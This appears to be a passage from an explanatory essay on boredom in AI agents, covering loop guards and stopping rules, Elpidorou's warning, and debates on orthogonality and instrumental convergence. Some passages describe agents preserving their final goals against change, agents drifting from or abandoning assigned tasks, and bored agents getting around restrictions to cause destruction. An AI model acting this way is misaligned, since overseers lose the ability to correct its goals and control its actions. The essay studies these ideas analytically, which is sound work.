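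Deployed agents usually rely on simpler rules for when to stop. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists a fixed step limit, typically 20 to 50, along with limits on time and money and a check on whether the last few steps changed anything. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents raises an error when an agent reaches its maximum number of turns, according to *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026). A step or turn limit stops an agent at the same point whether it is making progress or stuck.

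### One agent, with and without a guard

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TokenEconomizer*, describe a controller for coding agents that comes closer to a boredom signal. One part of it guards against failure loops. It gives each run a turn budget based on earlier successes in the same codebase:

*Budget* = *β* × (a high percentile of the number of turns in earlier successful runs)

where *β* is a safety margin greater than 1. After each action, simple rules look for repeated errors, frequent errors or a run that has gone over budget. If they find any of these, a language model reads a summary of the agent's recent actions and judges whether it is stuck. If so, the agent gets a message asking it to try something different, and a second such verdict ends the run. Another rule ends any run that reaches 2.5 times its budget while still showing heavy editing, many errors and a repeated failure.

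In one example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, tried to fix a bug in a software library called xarray. Without the controller, it edited the same file six times, ran tests three times and failed after 32 turns. With the controller, it had a budget of 10.25 turns. It still failed, but the guard stopped it at turn 25, seven turns sooner, because it had edited the file seven times, produced 14 error messages and repeated the same failure three times.

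The guard was more helpful with a bug in Sphinx, a program that produces documentation. The agent had edited one file 11 times without running a test when it received a message suggesting, among other things, that it reread what the failing test expected. It looked up the tests, ran them successfully and finished after 31 turns. The agent also succeeded without the controller, but it made 18 edits and took 42 turns.

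In these two comparisons, the controller also gave the agent tips about the codebase and removed tools it didn't need, so the results don't isolate the guard's effect. When Li and colleagues tested the guard alone on 277 tasks, it reduced costs by 7.1% with one model and 5.4% with another. The success rate rose by 1.5 percentage points with the first model and fell by 1.4 with the second.

The guard needs a judge as well as rules because a repeated error is a poor sign that a run will fail. In 60 runs without the controller, 9 of the 10 failed runs repeated an earlier error, but so did 36 of the 50 successful ones. An agent that gave up on a bug whenever an error recurred would abandon many bugs it would otherwise have fixed.

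This guard responds to failure, so it resembles frustration more than boredom. It also compares a run with earlier successes and doesn't account for whatever else the agent could be doing, so it would stop the agent at the same point whether ten urgent bugs were waiting or none.

### Other ways to save computation

In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained agents to avoid repeating themselves. They counted a loop whenever an agent repeated a tool call and got the same result. In the agent's own runs, they paired each repeated action with the next action that broke the loop, then trained the model to prefer the second. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model whose software regularly summarized its history, the share of tasks with a loop fell from 57.3% to 6.1%.

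Blocking repeated calls was much less effective. The agent still tried to repeat a call in 71% of tasks, compared with 14% after training. But the training produces a lasting tendency to avoid repeats, with no quantity that builds up as a task goes stale. The training also wouldn't affect an agent working through the proofreader's list, because every name is new.

Another approach is to ask the agent. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs to five leading models and asked them at every turn how much more budget they would need, or whether the task had become impossible. The models were too optimistic. On runs that eventually failed, they still judged success possible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget had been used. Even so, stopping each run the first time a model judged it impossible would have saved a good deal of computation.

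Monitoring a model's internal numbers may detect trouble sooner than watching its behaviour. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on these numbers to predict whether a run would fail. The classifiers were useful from the first round, when predictions from the agent's visible behaviour were barely better than chance. However, the three models tested were small, and a forecast of failure wouldn't detect a task that was going well but had become pointless.

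Stopping rules can also shorten the reasoning a model writes before answering. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, interrupted models at intervals to ask for a provisional answer. One model wrote 1,060 tokens on a problem about two people's ages. Its answer was 112 after 256 tokens and 109, the correct answer, after 512. It spent the remaining tokens confirming that answer. Dong and colleagues trained a rule to decide when stopping was safe. Developers can also train the model itself to decide. The survey *Don't Overthink It* (2025) describes a method that rewards a correct answer more the earlier the model stops. But stopping because the answer has settled is different from boredom, since the model has finished.

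| Mechanism | Computation saved | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|
| Training against repeated actions | 47% of tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model, 29% with a 32-billion one | +0.8 and +7.1 percentage points |
| Stopping when the agent judges the task impossible | 28–64% of tokens in failed runs | −1.6 to −4.2 points |
| Stopping when internal numbers predict failure | 25–60% of all tokens | Loses about one in ten runs that would have succeeded |
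| Learned rule for ending reasoning | 22.7% of tokens on average | −2.4 to −2.9 points on mathematics with Qwen3 models |

The savings aren't directly comparable, since the tasks and models differ and one row covers only failed runs. Dong and colleagues also found that cutting off every question at the same length saved 20.5% on average, almost as much as their learned rule. The learned rule was clearly better on arithmetic but worse on a set of multiple-choice questions. A signal that monitors progress therefore has to outperform a fixed cutoff, and it may not always do so.

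Two other methods come closer to measuring the rate of progress. In *Conformal Thinking*, Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026) stop a model if its confidence in its answer doesn't rise on schedule. This saved computation when at least half the questions were too hard for the model, but added little when three quarters were solvable. *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (2026) describes a controller that chooses a search agent's next step based mainly on the share of documents the agent hasn't seen before. This is close to the information theory of boredom, but irrelevant new documents would keep the share high, which is a version of the noisy-TV problem. Neither method weighs the value of an unrelated task.

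### Slow work and dull duties

Some models already switch between ideas too readily. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) describes "underthinking", in which reasoning models abandon promising ideas too early. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a finding that wrong answers contained 418% more switches than correct ones. Part of this difference may be because hard problems cause both more switching and more mistakes. But *SteadyThought* (2026) reports that models often find early an idea that could lead to the right answer, and then keep switching anyway.

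The same thing happens in longer tasks. In *Agentic Auto-Scheduling* (2025), a language model trying to make programs run faster often stopped too soon after several failures, so the researchers had their software prompt it to continue. A boredom signal could make this worse, because some work, such as a long mathematical proof, shows no measurable progress for hours and then succeeds all at once. An agent that judged such work by recent progress would quit too early.

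Dull duties are a particular problem because their value often comes from rare events. Suppose an agent regularly checks a server's log for signs of a break-in. Each check costs $1, and one in 1,000 finds a break-in early enough to save $5,000, so the average check saves $5. After 900 checks without an incident, the agent's recent progress is zero. Yet the chance of finding nothing in 900 checks is 0.999⁹⁰⁰, or about 41%, so this record is only weak evidence that the duty is worthless.

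Existing loop detectors could make this mistake. Chen and colleagues report that OpenHands, a platform for software agents, flags an agent as stuck when the same action returns the same result four times in a row. An agent that kept rereading an unchanged log would be flagged too. Their training seems to discourage wasteful repetition more than useful repetition, since the share of repeated calls that returned something new rose from 30% to 70%. But an agent can't know whether a log has changed until it checks, so the check is worth making even when nothing has changed.

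A signal that tracked total expected value, including the harm a check might prevent, would avoid this problem if the estimates were good. Designers could also limit what the signal is allowed to change. For example, an agent bored with checking the log might be allowed to write a script to monitor it, but not to abandon the task without permission.

An agent free to choose its own alternatives might also drift from its assignment. Metoyer's agents did something like this when they could reset their artificial needs. *Can Boredom be Computational?* (Abd Rabuh and abou-foul, 2026) suggests that boredom could instead reduce drift if agents used idle periods to review past decisions and plan ahead. The proposal comes without measurements and concerns agents that have nothing to do. An agent that paused to reflect during a dull job could still neglect it.

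### Elpidorou's warning

In Scientific American's *What Happens if an AI Gets Bored?*, the philosopher Andreas Elpidorou argues that a bored AI could become destructive or even sadistic. He thinks smarter and more autonomous machines are likely to get bored, because boredom keeps learning agents from getting stuck. He argues that we should worry about how they would respond, since boredom has led people to start forest fires, steal a tank and give themselves electric shocks. He adds that an advanced AI's demand for engagement may grow faster than its opportunities for it, so people who confined the AI would also have to entertain it.

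Even if the first premise is true, the argument doesn't require the machine to feel anything. Elpidorou identifies boredom with its function, and an unfelt signal can still lead an agent to neglect its task. Feeling may matter more to the evidence about people. If people give themselves shocks because boredom is so unpleasant that pain is a relief, a machine that felt nothing wouldn't have that reason to harm itself. The danger would then depend on how much weight the signal had compared with the agent's other goals, such as avoiding damage.

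Whether boredom leads to destruction depends largely on whether the agent can choose its own remedy. Boredom doesn't determine what to do instead, so a bored person with matches may start a fire. An agent that could only switch to an approved task, ask for help or stop would have few ways to cause harm out of boredom, unless it could get around those restrictions. That would be especially worrying if the agent also sought novelty, because breaking something often produces more surprising results than leaving it alone.

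The human cases are also weak evidence for Elpidorou's claim that bored machines "will misbehave". They are striking exceptions among the many times people have been bored, and he himself describes the push from boredom as neither good nor bad. In the survey by Bieleke and colleagues, people's urge to escape boredom was about equally related to useful and harmful responses. Elpidorou's argument gives designers a good reason to restrict and test the remedies available to an agent, but it doesn't show that the agent is likely to choose destructive ones.

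### The cost of an unpleasant signal

A boredom signal could also be bad for the agent. None of the mechanisms that save computation seems to require an unpleasant state, and the guard used by Li and colleagues isn't part of the agent. The question is harder when the signal is built into an agent that might be able to feel. Such an agent would count as bored under Elpidorou's definition, but showing that it suffers would require a further argument.

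We can't tell from an agent's choices whether its boredom signal has to be unpleasant. Suppose a stale task is worth 3 units to an agent and a fresh one is worth 4. A designer could penalize the stale task by 2, making the values 1 and 4, or give the fresh one a bonus of 2, making them 3 and 6. The difference is 3 either way, so the agent would choose the fresh task equally readily. The bonus might be more like curiosity, which people usually enjoy.

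This would help only if the difference between a penalty and a bonus affects how the agent feels. If a state is unpleasant because it drives an agent away from what it is doing, the two designs could be equally unpleasant. Nobody knows which of these views, if either, is true of machines, and the low wellbeing scores that models get for tedious tasks are not enough to resolve the question.

If the function does require an unpleasant state, designers would have to weigh that against the benefits. The signal is useful only when the agent can act on it. An agent that had to check names all day and couldn't change its method or stop would be in that unpleasant state without any benefit, and a company might run thousands of copies of it. The simplest solution would be to leave the signal out and use an outside monitor to detect wasted effort. If the agent needed the signal for other work, its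 designers could vary its tasks or let it hand the dull ones back. These measures would also reduce the danger that Elpidorou describes, because his most worrying case is a bored AI that can't leave. Training the agent not to complain would leave any suffering in place and make it harder to detect.

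## Would any intelligent agent come to have boredom?

Designers can leave a boredom signal out of an agent, but some people argue that any capable agent would end up with one anyway. Every agent has limited time and incomplete knowledge of its options, so it has to balance exploitation and exploration. Any agent that is good at getting what it wants must therefore have something that stops it from repeating itself, and proponents say this is boredom.

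### A universal instrumental value?

In his 2009 essay *In Praise of Boredom*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, rejected the argument that any intelligent agent would come to have boredom. Some readers defended the argument in their replies. One wrote that "boredom is best seen as being a universal instrumental value", meaning that agents with almost any final goal would have a use for it. The commenter reasoned that an agent that searches a large set of possibilities efficiently will avoid going back to the part it has just searched.

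Boredom in this sense can be selective. A gold-mining agent wouldn't tire of digging as long as it kept finding gold, but it would drop a line of research that had stopped producing results. Defenders also compare boredom to a Lévy flight, a search path of many short moves and a few long ones. Such a path keeps a foraging animal from covering the same ground repeatedly, but it is useful only while there is something left to find.

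### Paperclips and cheesecake

Yudkowsky agrees that agents have to balance exploration and exploitation, but he denies that they need human boredom to do it. He compares boredom to sex, which evolved because it leads to reproduction but which people enjoy even when they use birth control. Boredom may likewise have evolved because it made our ancestors explore. People now want "a steady trickle of mid-level novelty" for its own sake.

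His main example is an imaginary AI whose only final goal is to make paperclips. It would devote some resources to finding better ways of making them and the rest to gathering materials and producing paperclips with the best method found so far. Early on, the search would get a large share, because any improvement would benefit all later production. As improvements became smaller, the AI would shift resources from searching to producing, until it was only repeating the best known method. It would have explored as much as was worthwhile without ever becoming bored.

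*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a larger example. An AI with a billion galaxies wants to eat tasty cheesecake, and can find the best recipe only by trying them. It might use up one galaxy trying different cheesecakes for a million years, then turn the rest into the tastiest one. Since one galaxy is a billionth of its resources, the search is worthwhile if it makes the remaining cheesecake about a billionth tastier. This AI explores far more than any person could, but it uses almost all its resources to make the same cheesecake again and again.

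The commenter objected that Yudkowsky's paperclip maker stops exploring only because Yudkowsky imagined a search that runs out of things to find. Other defenders say that the search might never end, since some mathematical problems have no general solution method and an agent that needed answers would always have new cases to work on. But an agent has to solve only the cases it meets, and only if the answer is worth the effort. In well-understood games, such as chess endgames that computers have solved completely, play tends to become less varied as it approaches perfection. The physical world is much less well understood, so it is hard to say when searching for better methods would stop being worth the effort.

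The two sides also mean different things by boredom. The commenter means its function, while Yudkowsky mostly means a lasting preference for variety. An agent could have the function while it searches and no preference for variety afterwards. Yudkowsky thinks this preference matters a great deal. In a companion essay, *Value is Fragile*, he imagines a mind with nearly every human value except boredom, which replays one highly optimised experience until the end of time. If he is right, people who want a varied future can't rely on powerful AI systems to develop a preference for one on their own.

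### What counts as the same thing?

Even people who love variety don't get bored with every kind of repetition. Yudkowsky distinguishes three levels of repetition. The lowest includes processes such as breathing and cell division, which have to repeat for anything more interesting to happen. The highest includes very general activities, such as thinking or changing one's beliefs in response to evidence, which can take countless different forms. The middle includes things like playing the same level of a video game, and he thinks we should look for novelty here. Changing the colour of the game's pixels slightly each time wouldn't make it a new experience.

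Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with a conscious chess program. It is never bored, because each game seems different, with new opponents and positions. Then it becomes able to watch its own code run. It sees itself evaluate a position, sort the possible moves, extend the most promising one by a step and start again, as it did in every earlier game. If it judged sameness at this level, all chess would become boring at once, although its games hadn't changed. Yudkowsky calls this a small, unreasonable fear about his own work on intelligence and doesn't predict that it will happen. A mind that could edit itself might reasonably exempt its own algorithms from boredom.

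Some commenters proposed the simpler rule that people don't get bored with activities that are a means to something else. Players of a Mario game press the jump button thousands of times without minding, because jumping gets them to the next platform. But the proofreader's list still bores her, even though it is also a means to something else. As another comment suggested, it may matter more whether a person pays attention to the repeated action. An experienced driver isn't bored by changing gear because he hardly notices doing it.

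Another commenter doubted that Yudkowsky was describing human boredom, since many people seem happy to keep succeeding in the same way year after year. Yudkowsky replied that such lives look repetitive only from a distance, and that these people don't watch the same film every time they go to the cinema. Both descriptions can be accurate because they describe these lives at different levels of detail.

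The convergence argument faces a difficulty because the mathematics of exploration doesn't specify which experiences are alike. Two options count as different when they might lead to different amounts of whatever the agent wants. Two ways of bending wire could differ greatly to a paperclip maker, while all the world's paintings would be equally useless to it. An agent that explored perfectly by its own standards could therefore seem very repetitive to us. Yudkowsky adds that aliens who needed more variety than we do might seem chaotic to us and might never play one game long enough to get good at it.

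### A fixed world and a changing one

In a world that never changes, exploration can end. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) had a program learn an exploration signal to test what sort would be useful. They simulated many lifetimes, each with a new agent that started with no knowledge and learned from an intrinsic reward. Over these lifetimes, they adjusted this reward so that agents would do better at the actual task.

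In one test, an agent had 200 attempts to reach an invisible goal that stayed in the same place throughout its life. The learned reward encouraged the agent to visit new places until it found the goal, and then to keep going back there. This worked better than a count-based novelty bonus or a reward for prediction errors, because both of those continued to encourage exploration after the agent had found the goal.

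Uncertainty alone didn't make exploration worthwhile either. In another test, object A was worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. B's value was as uncertain as C's but could never be higher. The learned reward encouraged agents to try A and C and then stay with the better one, and it discouraged them from ever trying B.

Zheng and colleagues then made the values of two objects change during the agent's life. One of A and C was worth 1 and the other −1, and the values swapped every 250 attempts. A few attempts before a swap, the learned reward turned negative for the object that was currently best. The agent's choices became more varied, and it adapted quickly when the swap came. This looks a lot like boredom, because the agent became less attached to something that was still worth as much as before. But the swaps came at regular intervals, so the signal may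 have depended more on timing than on monotony.

An agent in a changing world might in fact need little more than a timetable. Suppose that looking at the alternatives costs *c*, that a better one appears with a small probability *λ* at each step, and that missing it costs *g* per step. If the agent looks every *k* steps, it will discover a change *k*/2 steps late on average, so

*Loss per step* ≈ *c*/*k* + *λgk*/2

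which is lowest when

*k* = √(2*c* / *λg*)

Suppose looking for changes reduces an agent's reward by 10, changes come about once in 1,000 steps, and each step that a change goes unnoticed reduces reward by 2. The agent should then look every 100 steps. If changes are 100 times rarer, it should look every 1,000 steps, and if the world never changes, it should stop looking. The agent keeps exploring as long as important things keep changing, but it doesn't have to grow tired of its present task between looks. A signal that responded to events would be more useful when changes came irregularly and the agent could detect early signs of them.

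Yudkowsky's paperclip maker might master the physics of bending wire and still have to deal with shifting metal supplies, or with intelligent rivals who adapted to whatever it did. It would have to keep exploring for as long as the rivals remained.

### How much future is left

The more often an agent can use what it learns, the more exploration is worth. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) tested whether being able to reuse knowledge is enough to make an agent explore without a bonus for exploring. They trained a language model with three billion parameters to predict the reward from each available action, using its record of earlier actions and results. In one task it chose among three slot machines, and in another it crossed a small grid with holes to reach a goal. The machines' odds and the grid's layout stayed the same for a while and then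 changed. Scores were scaled so that 0 matches random choice and 1 matches an agent that already knows the best policy.

| Average number of rounds before a change | Slot machines | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.04 | −0.05 |

The agents did much better when they had longer to use what they learned. They also needed memory, and when the model had access to only the last 32 tokens of its history, its score on the slot machines fell to about zero. With enough memory and repetition, the agents explored early and then settled on what worked, without a separate signal to make them explore.

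The scores are an imperfect measure of exploration, though, because an agent that explored equally in every condition would still benefit more from exploring over 30 rounds than over three. Rentschler and Roberts also trained the model on records of an agent acting at random, and gave it more random experience before each test. The trained agent didn't need a bonus for exploring, but much of the exploring had already happened through random behaviour.

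They also found that the slot-machine agent explored about as successfully when trained to maximize only the present round's reward, although theory suggests it should not explore at all. They suspect that the model's predictions vary with the details of its history, almost as if it were drawing each one at random from the range of plausible values. Choosing the option with the highest draw is an established method of exploring called Thompson sampling, which works because an uncertain option will sometimes draw a high value. If that is right, an agent can explore without estimating what exploration is worth. Exploration was less effective in the grid, where training the agent to ignore later rounds reduced its score from 0.67 to 0.41.

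A long future makes more exploration worthwhile, but in a world that doesn't change, most of it should come early. Yudkowsky wonders whether people might tolerate repetition better as they age because they have less time left to exploit anything new. But one commenter in their sixties reported becoming less tolerant of boredom and finding it harder to find anything interesting. A person may keep wanting novelty even with little time left, when a calculating agent would have less reason to explore.

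### One body or many copies

A person has to stop proofreading to look for something better, so she needs some way of deciding when to stop. An AI that can run many copies of itself can work and search at the same time. Out of a million copies making paperclips, it could assign ten to look for better methods and pass on anything they found to the rest. The search would reduce its output by a hundred-thousandth. No copy would need a boredom signal, and the copies still making paperclips could repeat the same motions until they received new instructions.

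The AI would still need to decide how many copies to assign to the search, and it should assign more when discoveries are more frequent and valuable. It would then use the information that boredom might provide in a person as part of its planning, much as a company can set its research budget without any of its employees being bored.

### Exact calculation and rough rules

The best argument that any intelligent agent would come to have boredom is that real agents can only approximate the total value of their actions. An agent that could calculate this value exactly would need nothing else to tell it when to explore. An agent that relies on rough rules might well benefit from a rule that makes it tire of unproductive work.

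*Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (2020) explains that training an agent only on its eventual rewards can in principle produce the best possible exploration, but is difficult in practice. According to *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023), some agents never learn to explore well this way, however long they train. If exploring lowers reward at first and the agent can't yet use what it finds, training teaches it to stop exploring, so it never gets the information it needs to learn how to exploit. Training a separate policy only to gather useful information avoids this problem.

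Peterson and Verstynen (2019) treat exploration, which builds a model of the world, and exploitation, which gains reward, as independent objectives that compete for control of behaviour. They prove that this arrangement has an optimal solution that is practical to compute. This makes a separate drive to explore look like a sensible design, especially for a learner that starts out knowing very little. It doesn't make such a drive inevitable, though, and a drive to gain knowledge would be closer to curiosity than to boredom.

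Experiments by Zheng and colleagues suggest that a separate signal is most useful when an agent differs from the ones trained before it. Agents with a memory that inherited a complete policy from earlier training did better than agents that had to learn from an inherited intrinsic reward. But the inherited policies did badly when the researchers reversed the effects of the agent's movements, while the reward also worked for agents with different available actions or a different learning algorithm. Like the agents that inherited only a reward, animals start life without most of the skills they will need. Their circumstances also differ from their parents', so a general dislike of unproductive activity might serve them better than fixed instructions. An AI that can copy everything it has learned into its successor has less need of such a dislike.

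A signal could also be useful early on and unnecessary later. One suggestion in online discussions of Yudkowsky's argument is to give a humanlike AI strong boredom during its "childhood" and let it fade as the AI learns to manage its time better. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* makes a related point about curiosity. An AI could notice that apparently pointless investigations have sometimes paid off, and adopt a policy of always checking strange noises but inspecting odd patches of ground only when doing so takes little effort. It could revise this policy much faster than evolution can revise an instinct. But this supposes a very capable agent that can examine and replace its own habits. A less capable one might keep whatever crude signal its training gave it.

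### What would converge

It is very hard for an agent to be capable without being sensitive to the value of its alternatives. Suppose an agent faces the same task on two occasions, and something better is available only on the second. If it does the same thing both times, it is making a mistake on one of them. An agent that does well in many different situations therefore has to respond to what else it could do, and some internal quantity has to represent that information. That quantity is a control signal in the wide sense, but it could simply be the estimated value of each option, with no separate part of the agent that monitors boredom.

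The signal doesn't have to be unpleasant. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that the chess program Stockfish plays better than any human without being happy or sad, and that an agent can respond to a disappointing result by just changing its predictions. Stockfish doesn't have to decide whether to keep playing chess, so it is a better example of skill without feeling than of exploration without feeling. But the calculation of when to explore doesn't depend on how the result feels.

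Intelligent agents are also unlikely to converge on human standards of sameness, because which differences are useful depends on what the agent wants. The same supplement's short answer to *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?* is that even if an AI did experience boredom, different things would bore it than bore humans. Agents with different final goals might still explore some of the same subjects, such as physics, because understanding them helps with almost any goal. They would probably diverge once they had learned what was useful.

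A love of variety is the trait intelligent agents are least likely to converge on, because it continues after exploration has stopped being useful. The students who gave up money to leave the uninformative number-guessing games may have shown something like this love of variety.

Even if Yudkowsky's argument is right, AI systems might still have such a preference, because training can produce traits that aren't inevitable. According to the supplement, language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as people did. A model that learned from human writing might pick up a taste for variety, along with human ideas of what counts as variety, but that would depend on its training, not its intelligence.

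## Does boredom show that intelligent agents revise their goals?

A bored intelligent agent might only switch activities for a while, or it might give up the goal its designers gave it. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence and would be as temperamental as a person. If someone offered it a game, it might reply, "I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." Davis recalled this passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* while thinking about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Deep Blue shows that a program can excel at a task without tiring of it. But it had no other activity to switch to, so it doesn't show what a more general mind would do.

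### The orthogonality thesis

People usually raise boredom as an objection to the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) defends in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An agent could be very skilled in this sense and want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate the digits of pi, or make as many paperclips as possible.

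Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind may be unable to hold very complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, also excludes goals so complex that they cripple the agent, such as one that takes twenty years to consult. Neither Bostrom nor Armstrong excludes goals because they are repetitive.

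Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* supports the thesis with a thought experiment in which an alien pays people a million dollars for every paperclip they make. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of paperclips. If a mind can work this out for money, another mind could work it out because it wants paperclips. The weak form of the thesis holds only that such a mind is possible, while the strong form adds that it needn't be twisted or defective, because wanting paperclips makes the problem no harder than being paid for them does.

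Armstrong's version concerns which agents can exist, and he doesn't try to show that their goals stay the same, so it is compatible with a machine that made paperclips for a century and then lost interest. A single machine like this wouldn't refute the strong form either. But if every intelligent paperclip maker lost interest, that would count against the strong form, because keeping the goal would then be an additional difficulty.

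*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) applies the thesis to trained systems. Training a very capable AI doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare, or an intrinsic aversion to power. By the same reasoning, training doesn't guarantee an aversion to repetition.

### The objection in three premises

*If Anyone Builds It* presents the boredom objection as a question about an AI that tries to make as many tiny titanium cubes as possible. Wouldn't it eventually get bored? To conclude that it would give up its goal, we need three premises:

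1. Any sufficiently intelligent agent gets bored of endless repetition.
2. Boredom makes agents drop goals.
3. The goals they drop include final goals.

The first premise is doubtful, because a capable agent has to respond to the value of its alternatives but doesn't need human-like boredom to do so. Even an agent that could get bored might not find the goals usually given as examples boring. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), the AI developer Ben Goertzel argues that a superintelligence is very unlikely to have "a really stupid goal". He thinks that one built to calculate pi and connected to the real world would probably end up pursuing something less idiotic.

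One reader took Goertzel to mean that the machine would get bored, and replied that pi was a terrible example. Some people happily spend their lives on pi, but their work is varied. They look for patterns in its digits, prove theorems about it, invent faster algorithms and build computers to run them. An agent that valued only the digits would care about a pattern only if it helped to produce more of them. The enthusiasts show that a narrow subject can hold someone's interest for decades, but not that anyone would enjoy repeating the same operation for that long.

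Another reader pointed out that Goertzel hadn't mentioned boredom. Goertzel's stated reason for thinking a superintelligence would be unlikely to have the goal of calculating pi was that the task may not require superintelligence. This isn't very convincing, because an agent that wants as many digits as possible can always use more computers and energy, and it would need a great deal of intelligence to get them.

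### Tasks, instrumental goals and final goals

The second and third premises depend on what we mean by dropping a goal. Suppose the proofreader's final goal is her family's welfare and her job is a means to it.

| What changes | The proofreader | A paperclip maker |
|---|---|---|
| Its present task | She puts the list aside, writes the letter and comes back | It stops bending wire for an hour to test a new machine |
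| An instrumental goal | She gives up on this job and looks for another way to support her family | It abandons its steel mine and starts recycling cars |
| A final goal | She stops caring how her family is doing | It stops wanting paperclips |

Boredom clearly makes people switch tasks. It may also make them revise instrumental goals, which an intelligent agent should be willing to do. Bostrom expects such an agent to change its instrumental goals routinely as it learns more. But most experiments on boredom record whether people leave a game, skip a video or choose a different picture, and none of those choices requires a change in what people ultimately care about.

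Decision theory makes the same distinction. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, another part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, explains it with a trip to buy orange juice. The expected utility of an action *a* is

*EU*(*a*) = Σₒ *P*(*o* | *a*) × *U*(*o*)

where *P*(*o* | *a*) is the probability that the action leads to outcome *o*, and *U*(*o*) is how much the agent likes that outcome. If a shopper learns that the shop has run out of juice, the probability of getting any falls and the trip is no longer worth making. She likes juice as much as before.

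In the model of boredom by Agrawal and colleagues, an agent's expectations of its tasks also change while its rewards stay fixed. Suppose an agent rewarded for making paperclips has a machine that produces 100 an hour. An untested machine would probably produce 90, but trying it would also provide information worth another 30 paperclips. Boredom with the present machine is therefore (90 + 30) − 100 = 20, and the agent should switch. Writing poetry produces no paperclips and teaches the agent nothing about making them, so its value is zero, and boredom will never lead the agent to write poetry, however many paperclips it has made.

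Programs with intrinsic rewards work in a similar way. Schmidhuber's controller moves on when it has nothing left to learn, but the rule for calculating its reward stays the same. Metoyer's agents seemed to give up their task when they could reset their artificial needs, but satisfying those needs was part of their reward from the start.

These models show that boredom can work as a control signal without changing a final goal. Their designers fixed the rewards in advance, so the models can't rule out changes to final goals.

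### Beneficial by what standard?

Bench and Lench write that boredom motivates people to pursue new goals when the old one is "no longer beneficial", which seems to support the third premise. On their account, the benefit fades along with the emotion, and another goal may then offer a greater reward. But comparing the two goals requires a standard that applies to both.

The standard could be something else the person values. Bench and Lench suggest that someone bored with a romantic relationship might pursue new goals with the same partner or look for a different one. If she wants closeness or excitement, either response changes only how she pursues that deeper goal.

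The standard could also be reproductive success. Bench and Lench describe some benefits of this kind, noting that unprotected sex with several partners increases the chance of conception as well as the risk of disease. Evolution could have produced a form of boredom that makes people stop caring about things they valued for their own sake, because ancestors who did so had more children. That would support the third premise for people, but a machine with a different history might have nothing like it.

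Finally, the goal itself could be the standard. To an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, the billionth is worth as much as the first. Part of what Bench and Lench describe happens after a person has achieved a goal or lost hope of achieving it, and this agent never reaches either point.

An agent may keep working on a goal even after achieving it. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can check repeatedly that there are 32. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but the agent will keep checking if nothing else has a higher expected value.

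### Why an agent might protect its goals

Bostrom also argues that most agents have a reason to keep their final goals, because they are more likely to achieve their present goals if they still have them in the future. Suppose an agent whose goal is to make paperclips expects to make a trillion if it keeps that goal, and a thousand if its goal changes to writing poetry. It uses its present goal to compare these futures, so it chooses to keep that goal.

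Arbital gives the example of Gandhi, who doesn't want anyone to be murdered. He would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he could foresee what he would do after taking it. Luke Muehlhauser, who was then running an AI safety research institute, makes the same argument in his exchange with Goertzel. He asks why an intelligent system would decide that its final goal was stupid and change it, when it has a reason to preserve that goal.

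According to *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, an AI that notices it keeps making overconfident predictions about biology experiments will want to correct them, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with accurate predictions. But if it notices that it wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall, it will see that this desire leads to such cheesecakes, which is what it wants. *If Anyone Builds It* says that if people called such an AI trapped by its goal, the AI could just as well ask why people are trapped by love for their families.

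Bostrom mentions several cases in which an agent might change its final goals. It might do so to win others' trust or because others care what its goals are. It might want to become the kind of agent that has certain values, such as compassion. It might also delete a part of its goals that takes a lot of storage and is unlikely ever to matter. None of these cases involves tiring of a goal, and an agent is unlikely to delete a goal it works on all day.

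In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler reject the claim that rational agents will tend to preserve their goals because doing so helps achieve them. An agent is instrumentally irrational if it fails to take the necessary means to a goal it has. Once it abandons a goal, it no longer has that goal, so abandoning it needn't be irrational in this way.

The timing argument may be right about rationality and still make little difference to what some agents do. If an agent chooses actions by how many paperclips they will eventually produce, it will give abandoning paperclips a low score. This reply doesn't work for an agent that considers only the present hour's output, because that agent gives no weight to what it will want tomorrow. In any case, the timing argument removes a reason to keep a goal without providing a reason to drop it, so it gives the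 boredom objection only limited support.

More importantly, the argument for goal preservation applies only when an agent can foresee a change in its goals and prevent it. People rarely choose to lose interest in something, and an agent could similarly lose a goal it had every reason to keep.

### People who stop loving things

Suppose a woman has played the piano for its own sake for ten years and then finds that she no longer cares about it. She seems to have lost a final goal through boredom, but perhaps what she valued was being absorbed in something difficult, and the piano no longer provides that. Or perhaps she never valued the piano as much as she thought.

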